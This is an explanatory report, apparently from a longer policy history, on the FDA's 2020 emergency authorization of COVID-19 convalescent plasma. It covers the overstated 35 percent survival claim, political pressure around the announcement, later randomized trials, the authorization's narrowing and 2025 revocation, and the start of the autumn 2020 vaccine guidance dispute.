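The comparison's one real strength was that doctors could not save the best plasma for the patients most likely to live. When the programme began, nobody could measure neutralizing antibodies in donated plasma in time, so blood centres kept samples for laboratories to test later, and doctors gave each unit without knowing its antibody level. In the Henry Ford study of hydroxychloroquine, by contrast, doctors had chosen who got the drug.

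But the two groups could still differ in other ways. A Johns Hopkins University review pointed out that, over time, the programme's patients had become younger, healthier and more likely to receive remdesivir, while the plasma had become stronger and doctors had begun giving it sooner. Patients given strong plasma might therefore have survived more often for reasons unrelated to antibodies. The Mayo researchers adjusted for many of these differences, but only using what hospitals had recorded.

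Even a perfect comparison of strong (high-titer) and weak (low-titer) plasma would not show how patients fare without plasma. Suppose 14 of every 100 patients die on low-titer plasma and 11 of every 100 on high-titer plasma, roughly the rates the FDA found in one group. The table shows what this would mean under three invented death rates for untreated patients.

| Deaths per 100 without plasma (invented) | Effect of low-titer plasma | Effect of high-titer plasma |
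|---|---|---|
| 17 | Saves 3 | Saves 6 |
| 14 | None | Saves 3 |
| 11 | Kills 3 | None |

The programme's data fit all three rows equally well. The last row is the least likely, but HHS listed a theoretical risk that antibodies could worsen the infection. It also noted that high-titer plasma was thought less likely to do so. No study of COVID-19 patients had found clear signs of antibodies worsening the infection.

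The FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* on the request acknowledged that there was no untreated group, but argued that the link between titer and survival was evidence that antibody was the active ingredient. That inference is reasonable, but it leaves open how many lives plasma saved, or whether it saved any.

### The death rates

The FDA and the Mayo Clinic had antibody measurements for plasma given to 4,330 patients. They counted a titer above 250 as high and compared deaths within seven days of the transfusion.

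| Patients | Number | Deaths, low titer | Deaths, high titer | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,330 | No significant difference | No significant difference | – | – |
| Not on a ventilator | 2,488 | 14% | 11% | 3 points | 21% |
| Not on a ventilator, under 80, treated within 72 hours of diagnosis | 932 | 11.3% | 6.3% | 5 points | 44% |

The absolute reduction is the difference between the two death rates. In the second row, 14 minus 11 is 3, so patients given high-titer plasma had three fewer deaths per 100 than those given low-titer plasma. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the low-titer rate, and 3 divided by 14 is 21 percent. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell from the relative one alone how many people benefit. If a disease killed 14 patients in 10,000 instead of 14 in 100, a treatment with the same 21 percent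 reduction would save three lives per 10,000 patients.

A benefit in the second row is consistent with the lack of one in the first. Patients not on ventilators made up 57 percent of the total, so if ventilated patients gained nothing, a 3-point reduction among the others would be less than 2 points across the whole group and easy to miss.

The 44 percent reduction deserves the least trust of the three, despite looking the most impressive, because the analysts picked that group after seeing the results. They had planned in advance to examine the other two. Anyone who tries enough combinations of age, timing and severity will eventually find one in which a useless treatment appears to work. The choice was not arbitrary, though, since theory had predicted that early treatment would work best. HHS put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 0.008. The FDA's reviewer wrote 0.0008,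 probably by mistake, since a gap that size among 932 patients would give about 0.008.

The estimate also shrank as more data came in. In early 2021, Villa, an FDA medical officer, reported in *Clinical Memorandum* that among more than 20,000 of the programme's patients, the death rate was only 7 percent lower with high-titer plasma (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 12 percent). The Mayo researchers' final paper looks much more favourable, with a 34 percent lower risk of death within 30 days for patients not on ventilators, according to the NHS summary *Convalescent Plasma Antibody Levels and the Risk of Death from Covid-19*. But the Mayo researchers compared only the strongest plasma with the weakest, which tends to produce a bigger contrast, and the FDA's 7 percent covers ventilated patients too. Neither analysis included untreated patients, and when RECOVERY later compared plasma with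 usual care, it found no reduction in deaths.

### Where the 35 percent came from

President Trump and Hahn both credited the 35 percent figure to the Mayo Clinic's study, but the study's leader, Scott Wright, told the news agency AFP that it did not come from Mayo's research, according to The Jakarta Post's *US health official apologizes for touting false plasma data* (2020). Arturo Casadevall of Johns Hopkins, one of the senior authors, said he did not know where the figure came from. BioPharma Dive noted that it was not in the FDA's memorandum either.

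The most direct evidence is an email Hahn received the evening before the announcement. Peter Marks, the career official who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and blood products, wrote that high-titer plasma had produced "a 35% improvement in survival" after seven days. He was describing patients under 80 who were not on ventilators and had received plasma within three days of diagnosis, the small group in the last row of the table above. But the death rates HHS gave for this group, 11.3 and 6.3 percent, amount to a 44 percent reduction. Marks had just received results for a new batch of plasma samples and may have used those, but nobody can check because his email gave no death rates.

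The fact-checking site FactCheck.org, in *Trump, Hahn Mischaracterize Data on COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (2020), traced three other calculations that arrive at 35 percent:

- In the Mayo researchers' preliminary paper, 13.7 percent of patients on the weakest plasma died within seven days, compared with 8.9 percent on the strongest. That is a relative reduction of 35 percent and an absolute one of 4.8 points, among 1,076 patients.
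- The same paper has a version adjusted for differences between the groups, based on 1,058 patients, which also gives 35 percent.
- The FDA told The New York Times that the number came from a graph in HHS's request, which follows the small group for 30 days. The Times read the survival rates off the graph as roughly 63 and 76 percent. Deaths would then fall from 37 to 24 percent, a relative reduction of 35 percent and an absolute one of 13 points.

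The graph probably overstates deaths. A death rate of 37 percent is implausibly high for the healthiest patients in the programme, because the Mayo Clinic reported 27.4 percent for everyone on medium-strength plasma, including those on ventilators. One possible reason is that patients who go home alive can drop out of such a graph, so it increasingly reflects those still in hospital.

Hahn's claim of 35 lives saved per 100 patients was wrong, whichever calculation it came from. The possible calculations imply between about 5 and 13 fewer deaths per 100 patients. In the group Marks described, about 11 of every 100 patients given weak plasma died in the first week, so even a perfect cure could have saved only about 11 per 100 in that time.

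Hahn made two further mistakes that attracted less notice. He described a 35 percent fall in deaths as a 35 percent improvement in survival. In the small group, survival rose from 88.7 to 93.7 percent, an improvement of about 6 percent. He also spoke as though the data compared strong plasma with no treatment, when they compared it with weaker plasma.

### The other evidence, and how wide the authorization was

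HHS also cited evidence from the use of plasma in earlier outbreaks, animal experiments, and published studies of COVID-19 patients. In hamsters, serum from recovered animals lowered the amount of virus in the nose and lungs if researchers gave it a day after infection. The effect was weaker if they gave it on the second day.

Only two randomized trials in COVID-19 patients had reported results, and both had stopped early. In Wuhan, 27 of 52 patients on plasma improved within 28 days, compared with 22 of 51 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the Netherlands, 6 of 43 patients on plasma died, compared with 11 of 43 without it. The difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, and the results were so uncertain that plasma could have cut the odds of death by 80 percent or more than quadrupled them. The Dutch team stopped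 because most patients already had high levels of their own antibodies by the time they received plasma.

The evidence favoured high-titer plasma given early, to patients not yet on ventilators, but the FDA authorized plasma for all hospitalized patients with COVID-19. It also authorized low-titer plasma, if labeled as such, and let doctors decide whether to use it.

The reasoning for this was weak. The reviewer included ventilated patients because, without an untreated group, the data could not rule out that plasma helped them. This made a flaw in the study a reason to use the treatment more widely. The case for low-titer plasma was odder, since the main evidence that plasma worked was that patients who received low-titer plasma did worse than those who received high-titer plasma. A practical defence is that limiting the EUA to high-titer plasma would have excluded many units, and weak plasma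 might be better than none. But a narrower EUA would have matched the evidence better, and the FDA removed low-titer plasma from the authorization less than six months later.

### NIH's objections and the President's deadline

The FDA had planned to authorize plasma in about the second week of August, before the convention became an issue. On 31 July, Robert Kadlec, the HHS preparedness chief who had also approved the hydroxychloroquine request, told the agency that a request for plasma was coming. Then Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and other senior officials objected that the data on effectiveness were too weak, and the FDA postponed the decision to gather more evidence.

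American Oversight's *Records Show Frustration at FDA as Agency Prepared to Authorize Convalescent* (2021) describes emails in which Marks complained that the FDA, not NIH, decides whether a product meets the EUA standard, and that someone had leaked a confidential meeting to The New York Times. He was right about who decides, but section 564 also requires the FDA to consult the director of NIH where circumstances allow, so Collins was doing what Congress had asked of him.

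The White House had been following the timing closely. On 10 August, a senior HHS official told the FDA to keep the White House communications team informed of when the EUA would arrive. Hahn recalled Collins saying at a meeting that the President had expressed dismay that NIH might be putting up roadblocks. According to press reports that the subcommittee cites, Trump told Collins that his polling looked good but that the doctors were "killing" him. He reportedly wanted the authorization by Friday 21 August, before the convention, and said otherwise it wouldn't matter.

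Some political appointees already took the outcome for granted. On 19 August, Paul Alexander, an adviser at HHS, sent Hahn a summary of plasma studies "to help give us cover in our decisions". On 21 August, Hahn's chief of staff, Keagan Lenihan, wrote to the FDA's chief counsel that she would like to be able to tell Mark Meadows, the President's chief of staff, that it was done.

The deadline passed without a decision. On Saturday 22 August, in a tweet tagging Hahn, Trump accused the "deep state, or whoever" at the FDA of obstructing trials of vaccines and treatments to delay results until after the election. There was no evidence for this, and NIH's doubts about the data had delayed the plasma decision. Meadows said that weekend that FDA scientists needed to "feel the heat" (Reichmann and Perrone, 2020, *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus*).

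Hahn asked the Vice President's chief of staff for advice, then phoned Trump that afternoon. By his own account, Hahn told Trump that the FDA was close to a decision or had already made one. Lenihan texted colleagues that Trump had said a lot of false things to Hahn about what the authorization was, and that they needed to get his talking points right. That evening, Marks told Hahn to expect a signed EUA by morning.

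### The press conference and the apology

The White House arranged a press conference for Sunday evening, and the FDA called the authorization "Another Achievement in Administration's Fight Against Pandemic" in its press release. Emily Miller, a former reporter for the pro-Trump television network One America News, helped prepare Hahn. She had just become the agency's head of media affairs at the White House's insistence. Hahn wrote to his team that he liked the "35% increase in survival", and Miller advised him to always be positive and to use real language.

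Hahn began accurately, saying that plasma was safe and showed promising efficacy. He then misstated the 35 percent as 35 lives saved per 100 patients, and repeated the mistake when a reporter asked whether the treatment was merely promising or had been shown to work. Trump claimed that the Mayo study had proved a 35 percent reduction in deaths and that the FDA had found plasma "very effective", though the FDA had found only that it may be effective. Azar called it a major advance. Afterwards, an official FDA Twitter account also wrongly announced that plasma had benefited 35 percent of patients.

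Hahn apologized on Twitter that Monday night. He called the criticism "entirely justified" and said the data showed a relative reduction in risk, not an absolute one. He did not mention that the comparison was with patients given weaker plasma. He told the subcommittee that he had not cleared the apology through the usual channels. Some officials were angry, and Alexander insisted that Hahn had nothing to correct. HHS soon told the FDA to cancel its contract with the communications consultant who had advised Hahn to apologize. The subcommittee thought this might have been retaliation. Neither Trump nor Azar corrected what they had said.

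Hahn may have misread Marks's email, which already used the misleading phrase about survival. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, found it "mind-boggling" that someone with experience of clinical trials could make the error. Jonathan Darrow of Harvard Medical School was more forgiving, telling Mezher (2020), in *Lawmakers, experts raise questions after convalescent plasma EUA*, that drug makers often advertise relative reductions and that it would be more useful to make everyone report absolute ones. That is good advice, but Hahn went further than leaving out the absolute figure by stating a false one. He had also chosen to lead with the most flattering number available. The planned analysis found a reduction of three deaths per 100 patients, and only among those not on ventilators.

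### How much the pressure changed

Hahn denied that politics had played any part and said that career scientists had made the decision. The emails support his second claim. Marks and his colleagues favoured the EUA before the President's tweet. On 19 August, Marks wrote that the FDA did not intend to let the additional data change the outcome. On 22 August, he wrote that the new dataset was smaller than he would have liked but that the decision stood.

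The emails do not show that the scientists were free of pressure, because the White House was asking about timing at least 12 days before the tweet. They also make the extra review look like a formality. If Marks had already decided that new data would not change the outcome, NIH's objection did little more than delay the authorization.

The authorization still had a respectable scientific and legal basis. Plasma appeared fairly safe. Among the programme's first 20,000 patients, fewer than 1 percent had a serious transfusion reaction. About 3 percent had a serious heart problem, but doctors judged most of these unrelated to the plasma. Serious side effects were about as common as with ordinary plasma in severely ill patients. With modest risks and some sign of benefit, plasma had a better case for meeting the "may be effective" standard than hydroxychloroquine had in March. Scott Gottlieb,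 Hahn's predecessor as commissioner, thought plasma probably helped a little and that the data met the legal test, though he wanted better studies.

Access was another argument for the EUA. Casadevall said that well-resourced hospitals could already get plasma, while understaffed hospitals in poorer areas struggled with the programme's paperwork. Boulware replied that the supply was limited and that his hospital already used all the plasma it could get. Both could be right, since an EUA could spread the same amount of plasma more evenly without treating more people.

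Trump claimed some credit at the press conference, saying "We broke the logjam over the last week" (Hoffman and Fox, 2020, *FDA commissioner defends authorization of convalescent plasma*). He may have been exaggerating, since Marks had told Hahn on 21 August that he expected the last results by the 23rd, and the FDA might have acted that day without the tweet. Without any political pressure, it would probably still have authorized plasma in August or soon after, though perhaps it would have taken NIH's objections more seriously. Political pressure had a much clearer effect on the announcement. The White House chose the setting and the timing, had installed the official who coached Hahn, and presented a tentative finding as a breakthrough.

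### The treatment guidelines panel

On 1 September, the panel that writes NIH's treatment guidelines published its own assessment after reviewing the FDA's analyses, including unpublished data. *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel's Statement on the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) found "insufficient data to recommend either for or against" plasma. The panel said that doctors should not consider plasma standard care and that only well-controlled randomized trials could show whether it worked. It cited the 14 and 11 percent death rates and the lack of any overall difference, but not the unplanned subgroup or the 35 percent figure.

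The panel was not neutral, because NIH's leaders had opposed the EUA, but it made no factual claim that the FDA's reviewer disputed. The reviewer had also written that randomized trials remained necessary, and HHS had stated in its request that plasma was not a new standard of care. The FDA had to decide whether doctors could use plasma while its value was unknown, and the panel had to decide whether to advise them to use it. An honest reading of the same data could support authorizing plasma before there was enough evidence to recommend for or against using it.

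The disagreement mattered because the trials still needed volunteers. Experts told the Boston Globe that patients would demand plasma rather than risk a placebo, according to KFF Health News' *FDA's Authorization Of Convalescent Plasma Launches Torrent Of Questions* (2020). Boulware expected Hahn's figure to make this worse, since a patient who believed plasma saved 35 percent of people would have little reason to join a trial. The FDA had urged researchers to continue their trials unchanged and doctors to keep enrolling patients, but, as with hydroxychloroquine, it had made the treatment easier to get outside the studies that could show whether it worked.

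## Convalescent plasma, 2020 to 2025: later trials, narrowing and revocation

On 23 August 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorization (EUA) for convalescent plasma in hospital patients with COVID-19. Randomized trials later found that it did not save lives among hospital patients in general. Some trials found a benefit in people treated outside hospital in the first days of illness, whom the EUA had not covered. The FDA narrowed the EUA twice in 2021 and revoked it on 27 August 2025.

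### Trials in hospital patients

RECOVERY, the British trial that settled the question of hydroxychloroquine, began testing plasma on 28 May 2020. The investigators randomly assigned 5,795 patients to plasma plus usual care and 5,763 to usual care alone (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021, *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*). Patients in the plasma group were meant to receive two units from different donors. The blood services supplied only plasma that passed an antibody cutoff stricter than the one the FDA used for high-titer plasma.

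After 28 days, 24 percent of each group had died. The ratio of the death rates was 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.07, so the data were consistent with anything from about two fewer deaths per 100 patients to about two more. On 14 January 2021 the data monitoring committee advised that enrolling more patients was unlikely to reveal a worthwhile benefit, and the investigators closed the comparison the next day.

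Smaller trials had produced more hopeful results. Abani and colleagues combined ten of them, with 1,495 patients, and found a ratio of 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 1.04. When they added RECOVERY, the ratio rose to 0.98.

According to the FDA's December 2021 evidence review, the results of two other large trials were consistent with RECOVERY's. REMAP-CAP, which ran in four countries, compared 1,084 critically ill patients who received plasma with 916 who did not. Plasma had no significant benefit for survival or days without life support. CONCOR-1 enrolled 940 patients in Canada, the United States and Brazil and stopped early because a benefit had become unlikely. In the plasma group, 32.4 percent of patients needed a breathing tube or died within 30 days, compared with 28.0 percent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Serious adverse events were also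 more common with plasma (33.4 percent versus 26.4 percent).

In CONCOR-1, the results depended on which antibodies the plasma contained, and patients who received plasma from one supplier did worse. This gives some support to a possibility that the August 2020 analysis had not ruled out, that strong plasma had looked good partly because weak plasma did harm. Other trials did not find the same pattern.

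### Early treatment outside hospital

The FDA's review also covered the main trials in outpatients.

| Trial | Patients | Time since first symptoms | Result, plasma against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libster et al., Argentina | 160 older adults at high risk | Under 72 hours | Severe respiratory disease: 16% against 31% |
| CSSC-004, United States | 1,225 adults | Up to 8 days | Admission to hospital for COVID-19: 2.9% against 6.3% |
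| C3PO, United States | 511 high-risk emergency department patients | Up to 7 days | Disease progression: 30.0% against 31.9% |
| COMPILEhome, two European trials | 797 adults aged 50 or over | Up to 7 days | Admission to hospital or death: odds ratio 0.92 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.42) |

The first two trials found a benefit, and the others found no clear one. CSSC-004 is the stronger of the two positive trials because it was much larger and gave the control group ordinary plasma, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the antibodies. In that trial, convalescent plasma prevented about three hospital admissions per 100 people treated. The Argentine trial was small and stopped at 76 percent of its target enrollment, but the benefit was larger among patients whose plasma had more antibodies, as expected if the antibodies were responsible.

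C3PO is harder to fit into this pattern. It gave plasma with high antibody levels to high-risk patients within a week of their first symptoms. By chance, more patients in the plasma group were admitted to hospital during their first visit, and excluding everyone admitted at that visit makes plasma look better. But the investigators ran that analysis after seeing the results, and even then the difference could have been due to chance.

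### Why timing and antibody level matter

David Sullivan, who led plasma trials at Johns Hopkins University, told KFF Health News, "It's all dose and time." Most people start making their own antibodies five to 15 days after their first symptoms, and 90 percent have them by day ten. Transfused antibodies add little after that. The typical RECOVERY patient enrolled on day nine, and 62 percent of those tested already had antibodies. By the time people are seriously ill, the body's own reaction also causes most of the damage, as the Mount Sinai doctor Nicole Bouvier explained to Michigan Public (2021), so blocking the virus helps less.

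The dose matters because a transfusion dilutes the plasma. A typical unit in the Mayo Clinic's programme contained 250 millilitres with a titer of about 450. An adult has around three litres of plasma, so the titer falls to about 35 after the transfusion. The FDA compared this with monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies manufactured in bulk. Plasma reached about 35 times the concentration needed to halve infection in the laboratory, while monoclonal antibodies reached about 1,200 to 33,000 times.

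Timing doesn't fully explain the trial results. Among patients who had no antibodies of their own when they joined RECOVERY, 32 percent died with plasma and 34 percent without it, which is consistent with no effect. The FDA concluded that neither an antibody test nor the number of days since symptoms began could reliably identify hospital patients who would benefit.

Some leaders of the US plasma effort think RECOVERY tested the treatment in the wrong people. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, point out that doctors have known since the 1890s to give such treatments early. This is reasonable biology, but it also counts against the EUA, because the FDA had authorized plasma for hospital patients however long they had been ill, which is roughly the use RECOVERY tested. Paneth and colleagues also object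 that RECOVERY counted 494 patients in the plasma group who never received any. That objection is weak, because dropping those patients would have spoiled the random comparison, and they were only 9 percent of the group, too few to hide a large benefit.

### The two revisions of 2021

On 4 February 2021 the FDA removed low-titer plasma from the EUA. In the memorandum behind that decision, the agency's reviewer described an Indian trial of 464 patients in which plasma did not prevent severe illness or death. The typical donor in that trial had an antibody titer of 40, lower than the 90 that the typical recipient had before the transfusion. The FDA also told doctors to give high-titer plasma early in a hospital stay, with more leeway for patients whose immune systems could not make enough antibodies.

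The best evidence for early treatment at that point was the Argentine trial, which enrolled only patients who were not in hospital. Yet the FDA cited it to keep plasma available in hospitals, and declined to extend the EUA to outpatients. It reasoned that some people reach hospital within days of falling ill, and that most outpatients recover without treatment while a transfusion can occasionally kill. Both points are sensible, but the result was that plasma stayed authorized for a group in which no large trial had shown that it worked.

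RECOVERY had announced its preliminary result three weeks earlier. Before acting on it, the FDA reasonably wanted to know how long the patients had been ill and how many antibodies they had. The RECOVERY investigators published those details on 10 March, according to *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*, which reports on another plasma trial. Because of those details, that trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it six days later. The FDA did not change which patients could receive plasma until 28 December. It had revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA ten days after RECOVERY announced its result for that drug.

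Doctors moved away from plasma faster than the FDA did. Paneth and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of US hospital patients with COVID-19 received it in the autumn and early winter of 2020, and about 10 percent by March 2021. They note that deaths rose as its use fell. But patients, treatments and virus variants were changing at the same time, so that correlation is weak evidence to set against a randomized trial. By then the government had awarded more than $800 million to organizations that collected and administered plasma, according to *The COVID 19 plasma boom is over*.

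In December the FDA applied the legal test separately to different patients:

- For hospital patients with normal immune systems, the risks of a transfusion now outweighed a benefit that the trials had shown to be unlikely.
- For outpatients with normal immune systems, early plasma still met the "may be effective" standard. But it failed the comparison of benefits and risks because better treatments existed. Monoclonal antibodies had cut hospital admissions or deaths by 70 to 85 percent in trials, and the antiviral Paxlovid by 88 percent.
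- For patients with weakened immune systems, in or out of hospital, high-titer plasma passed both parts.

The evidence for that last group was thin, and the FDA acknowledged that well-controlled studies were lacking. In one study, 143 blood cancer patients who received plasma had a 40 percent lower death rate than 823 similar patients who did not, but doctors had chosen whom to treat. REMAP-CAP's investigators estimated a probability of about 90 percent that plasma helped the trial's 126 patients with immune deficiencies. The biological argument was stronger than the data. People who cannot make antibodies may still need them weeks into an infection.

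### The licence and the revocation

On 10 December 2024 the FDA licensed high-titer plasma for patients with weakened immune systems, the use the EUA still covered. A licence is the ordinary form of approval for a blood product. On 13 August 2025 the HHS preparedness office, which held the EUA, asked the FDA to revoke it, and the agency did so two weeks later.

The FDA (2025) gave four reasons in its revocation letter and repeated them in the accompanying memorandum. The preparedness office had asked for the revocation, licensed plasma was available for the same use, few patients were still receiving plasma under the EUA, and the licensed supply should meet the need. Hospitals could use up plasma they already had.

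The FDA's legal ground was that revocation was "appropriate to protect the public health or safety", but it cited no new evidence of harm and did not find that plasma had stopped working. It had revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA because the drug no longer met the legal test, whereas plasma had a replacement that met a stricter test.

Better evidence also came from a European trial called COVIC-19, which Villa (2025) assessed in *Clinical Review Memo* as part of Stanford Blood Center's application for its own licence. The trial randomly assigned about 120 people with weakened immune systems and mild COVID-19 to usual care with or without two units of plasma very high in antibodies. None of the 59 people in the plasma group was hospitalised with worsening COVID-19 or died, compared with five of the other 58. The result is encouraging but fragile, because one such case in the plasma group would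 have made the difference easy to attribute to chance. Villa recommended approval, and Stanford became the second US blood centre with such a licence (AABB, *Stanford Blood Center Becomes Second Blood Center to Provide FDA-Licensed High-Titer COVID-19*, 2025).

The licences are weak evidence that the decision of August 2020 was right, because they cover a small group of patients and a much stronger product. Stanford takes plasma only from people who have recovered from COVID-19 and been vaccinated against it. On the test Stanford uses, its plasma averaged about 36,000 units in 2024, compared with a minimum of 1,280 under the narrowed EUA.

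### Whether wide access slowed the trials

By early August 2020, more than 53,000 Americans had received plasma through the Mayo Clinic's expanded access programme, while at least ten US randomized trials had enrolled only a few hundred people in total. The New York Times' *As Trump Praises Plasma, Researchers Struggle to Finish Critical Studies* (2020) reported that a trial in Boston had enrolled one patient of a planned 220, and one on Long Island about 80 of 500. Many patients and doctors did not want to risk a placebo when patients could be sure of getting plasma through the programme.

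Investigators described other obstacles. Elliott Bennett-Guerrero, who led the Long Island trial, said the epidemic in New York had subsided before he could finish. Columbia University's trial had 67 patients when local cases ran out, so its leaders flew plasma to Brazil to continue the trial there. Kinch adds in *How Politics Muddied the Waters on a Promising COVID-19 Treatment* that social distancing in hospitals made it harder to get patients' consent.

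Lack of money also held back a trial called CONTAIN. Liise-anne Pirofski, who helped lead it from the Bronx, told reporters that at first it had no funding and attracted little interest, according to The Hospitalist. With private donations it still enrolled 150 patients quickly at the peak of New York's epidemic, when the expanded access programme was already open. Pirofski did not know whether the EUA would hurt recruitment. CONTAIN had 190 patients soon after the FDA issued the EUA and finished with 941, so about 750 joined later, after the National Institutes of Health had provided money. The EUA did not make a trial impossible, though CONTAIN might have filled faster without it.

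Paneth and colleagues argue that the EUA encouraged research, citing two randomized plasma trials before it and 18 afterwards. That count is misleading because only two trials had published results by August 2020, but many others, including RECOVERY, were already under way. The American authorization probably had no effect on most of the 18.

Gustafson, Patel and colleagues (2022) provide the best data on whether US hospitals could have run more trials. In *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*, they matched the 2,239 sites in the expanded access programme against a public register of trials.

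| What the site had done | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started any trial in the two years before the pandemic | 1,246 | 55.7% |
| Started any COVID-19 trial before the EUA | 701 | 31.3% |
| Started a randomized trial of a COVID-19 drug or biological product before the EUA | 378 | 16.9% |
| Started a randomized trial of plasma before the EUA | 78 | 3.5% |

These figures support the programme organizers' claim that most of the hospitals would never have taken part in a trial. Nearly half had started none in two years, and for their patients the alternative to expanded access was probably no plasma. But 378 sites did start randomized trials of COVID-19 treatments. If each had enrolled about 31 patients in the same plasma trial, that trial would have been as large as RECOVERY's plasma comparison. This is only a rough indication of what was possible, because some of those sites were busy testing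 other drugs and nobody knows how many of the programme's patients they treated.

Britain tested plasma in RECOVERY, a trial already running across the country, and the national blood services supplied the plasma. Only 17 of the 5,763 patients in the usual care group received plasma, so it was evidently hard to get any other way. The investigators had a result from 11,558 people in under eight months.

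The US programme was planned for 5,000 patients but enrolled 105,717, about nine times as many as RECOVERY's comparison. The FDA's last analysis of the programme's data covered 23,118 patients. Strong plasma was associated with one fewer death per 100 patients within seven days than weak plasma, but there was still no untreated group.

Other researchers divided their patients among many small trials. *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19* pooled 33 randomized trials with 16,477 patients. RECOVERY accounts for about 70 percent of those patients, so the other trials averaged roughly 150 each.

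Wide access probably drew some volunteers away from the American trials, especially in hospitals that offered plasma both inside and outside a trial. The bigger problem was probably the lack of one large, funded trial that ordinary hospitals could easily join. The two problems are connected because the FDA and BARDA put their early effort into a national system for distributing plasma and did not build random assignment into it.

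### Why plasma lasted five years and hydroxychloroquine 79 days

By June 2020 the FDA had a large trial showing no benefit from hydroxychloroquine and a calculation showing that safe doses were too low to affect the virus, so there was no obvious group of patients who should keep getting the drug. Plasma's results were mixed, and after each disappointing trial there were still some patients it might help. The FDA could therefore narrow the EUA, first to plasma with more antibodies and then to patients who could not make their own.

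Plasma also seemed less dangerous than hydroxychloroquine. In the expanded access programme, doctors linked 597 serious reactions to about 112,000 transfusions, or 0.5 percent. RECOVERY recorded 16 severe allergic reactions in the plasma group and two in the comparison group, but no difference in deaths. Hydroxychloroquine had a long safety record too, but by the time the FDA revoked its EUA, reports of fatal heart problems in COVID-19 patients had been accumulating for weeks. When a treatment's risk is low, even a small possible benefit can outweigh it, as section 564 requires.

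Revoking the plasma authorization would also have restricted access more than revoking hydroxychloroquine's did. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine off-label after June 2020. Plasma had no approved version until the first licence in December 2024, so without the EUA, patients with weakened immune systems could have received it only under research rules or expanded access. That was a good reason to keep the narrow authorization of December 2021, but it does not justify keeping the broader one in the months before, when the FDA already had RECOVERY's full results and the EUA still covered hospital patients with normal immune systems.

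## COVID-19 vaccines, autumn 2020: a stricter standard kept under pressure

On 11 December 2020 the FDA authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. It applied the same flexible legal test it had used for hydroxychloroquine and plasma, but the evidence was far better. Months earlier, the FDA had told vaccine makers to submit results from a large randomized trial, with a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Those terms made an authorization before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible. The White House refused for about two weeks to let the FDA publish them, and relented on 6 October, hours after the agency had released them by another route.

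### What the FDA asked for

Section 564 sets a minimum, and the FDA may ask for more. Parasidis and colleagues write that for vaccines, the agency meant to come close to the standard for ordinary approval. The main reason is that vaccines go to healthy people. A patient in hospital with COVID-19 may sensibly accept an unknown risk, because the disease could kill them within days. A healthy 30-year-old has much less to gain, and a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 would injure 10,000 people if 100 million took the vaccine. In 1976 the US government rushed out a vaccine against a swine flu outbreak that never came. Parasidis and colleagues attribute dozens of deaths and thousands of injuries to that vaccine.

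The FDA set out its terms in a guidance document, which advises companies but does not bind them. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) lists the main ones:

- a median of at least two months' follow-up after vaccination in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval;
- safety data on more than 3,000 people who had received the vaccine;
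- at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group.

The FDA asked for severe cases in the placebo group because of a fear that a vaccine might make a later infection worse. Without those cases, it would have had nothing to compare the vaccinated group with.

At a conference, Peter Marks, head of the FDA's vaccine centre, explained why the agency wanted a median follow-up of two months (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). He was most worried about reactions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. These tend to appear within about six weeks to two months of vaccination, and a two-month median means that half the participants have passed that point.

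The number of people matters as much as the time. If none of 3,000 vaccinated people has a given reaction, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 40,000 people and gave half of them the vaccine, so a two-month median meant that roughly 10,000 vaccinated people had been followed for at least two months. If none of those 10,000 had the reaction, its rate would probably be below about 1 in 3,300. A rarer reaction could easily escape notice until millions had taken the vaccine. Marks acknowledged that the approach was "not perfect" and said the FDA would keep monitoring safety after authorization.

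As Parasidis and colleagues point out, the FDA's terms also did not require companies to show that a vaccine prevented severe illness, hospital admission or death. A vaccine could meet the benefit requirement by preventing mild cases.

### Why two months meant after the election

The FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's application. At that pace, Pfizer would have had to apply by 13 October to get an authorization on 3 November, and half the participants would have had to be two months past their last dose when it applied. They would have needed that dose by 13 August and, since Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, their first dose by about 23 July, but Pfizer didn't begin its large trial until 27 July.

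President Trump wanted a vaccine sooner. He told supporters that one might come before "a special date", and Mark Meadows, his chief of staff, asked Commissioner Stephen Hahn to shrink the timeline as much as possible, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Hahn recalled Trump saying that he wanted quick approvals to save lives. Political advantage and saving lives were both reasons to want a vaccine quickly, so nobody can cleanly separate the two motives.

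Trump came to see the two-month follow-up requirement as a manoeuvre against him. FDA officials could certainly see that it would probably delay authorization until after the election. But Hahn said they had chosen two months over the summer, after reviewing the scientific literature and the agency's own experience of when side effects appear, and had told companies then, while they were still designing their trials. The World Health Organization's proposed criteria, which Marks sent Hahn in late September, called for more safety data than the FDA's did.

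### The blocked guidance

In September the FDA sent its draft guidance to HHS and the White House for clearance. Hahn's chief of staff hoped to publish it on September 23, when Hahn was due to testify in the Senate, and expected a deputy chief of staff at HHS to take only "a quick look".

Instead, Secretary Azar and two of his aides questioned the timeline and the scientific reasoning in meetings and calls. Meadows and others at the White House objected to the 60 days. Hahn refused to change the document. He told the subcommittee that the press would have found out about any change, and that this would have further reduced confidence in the vaccines.

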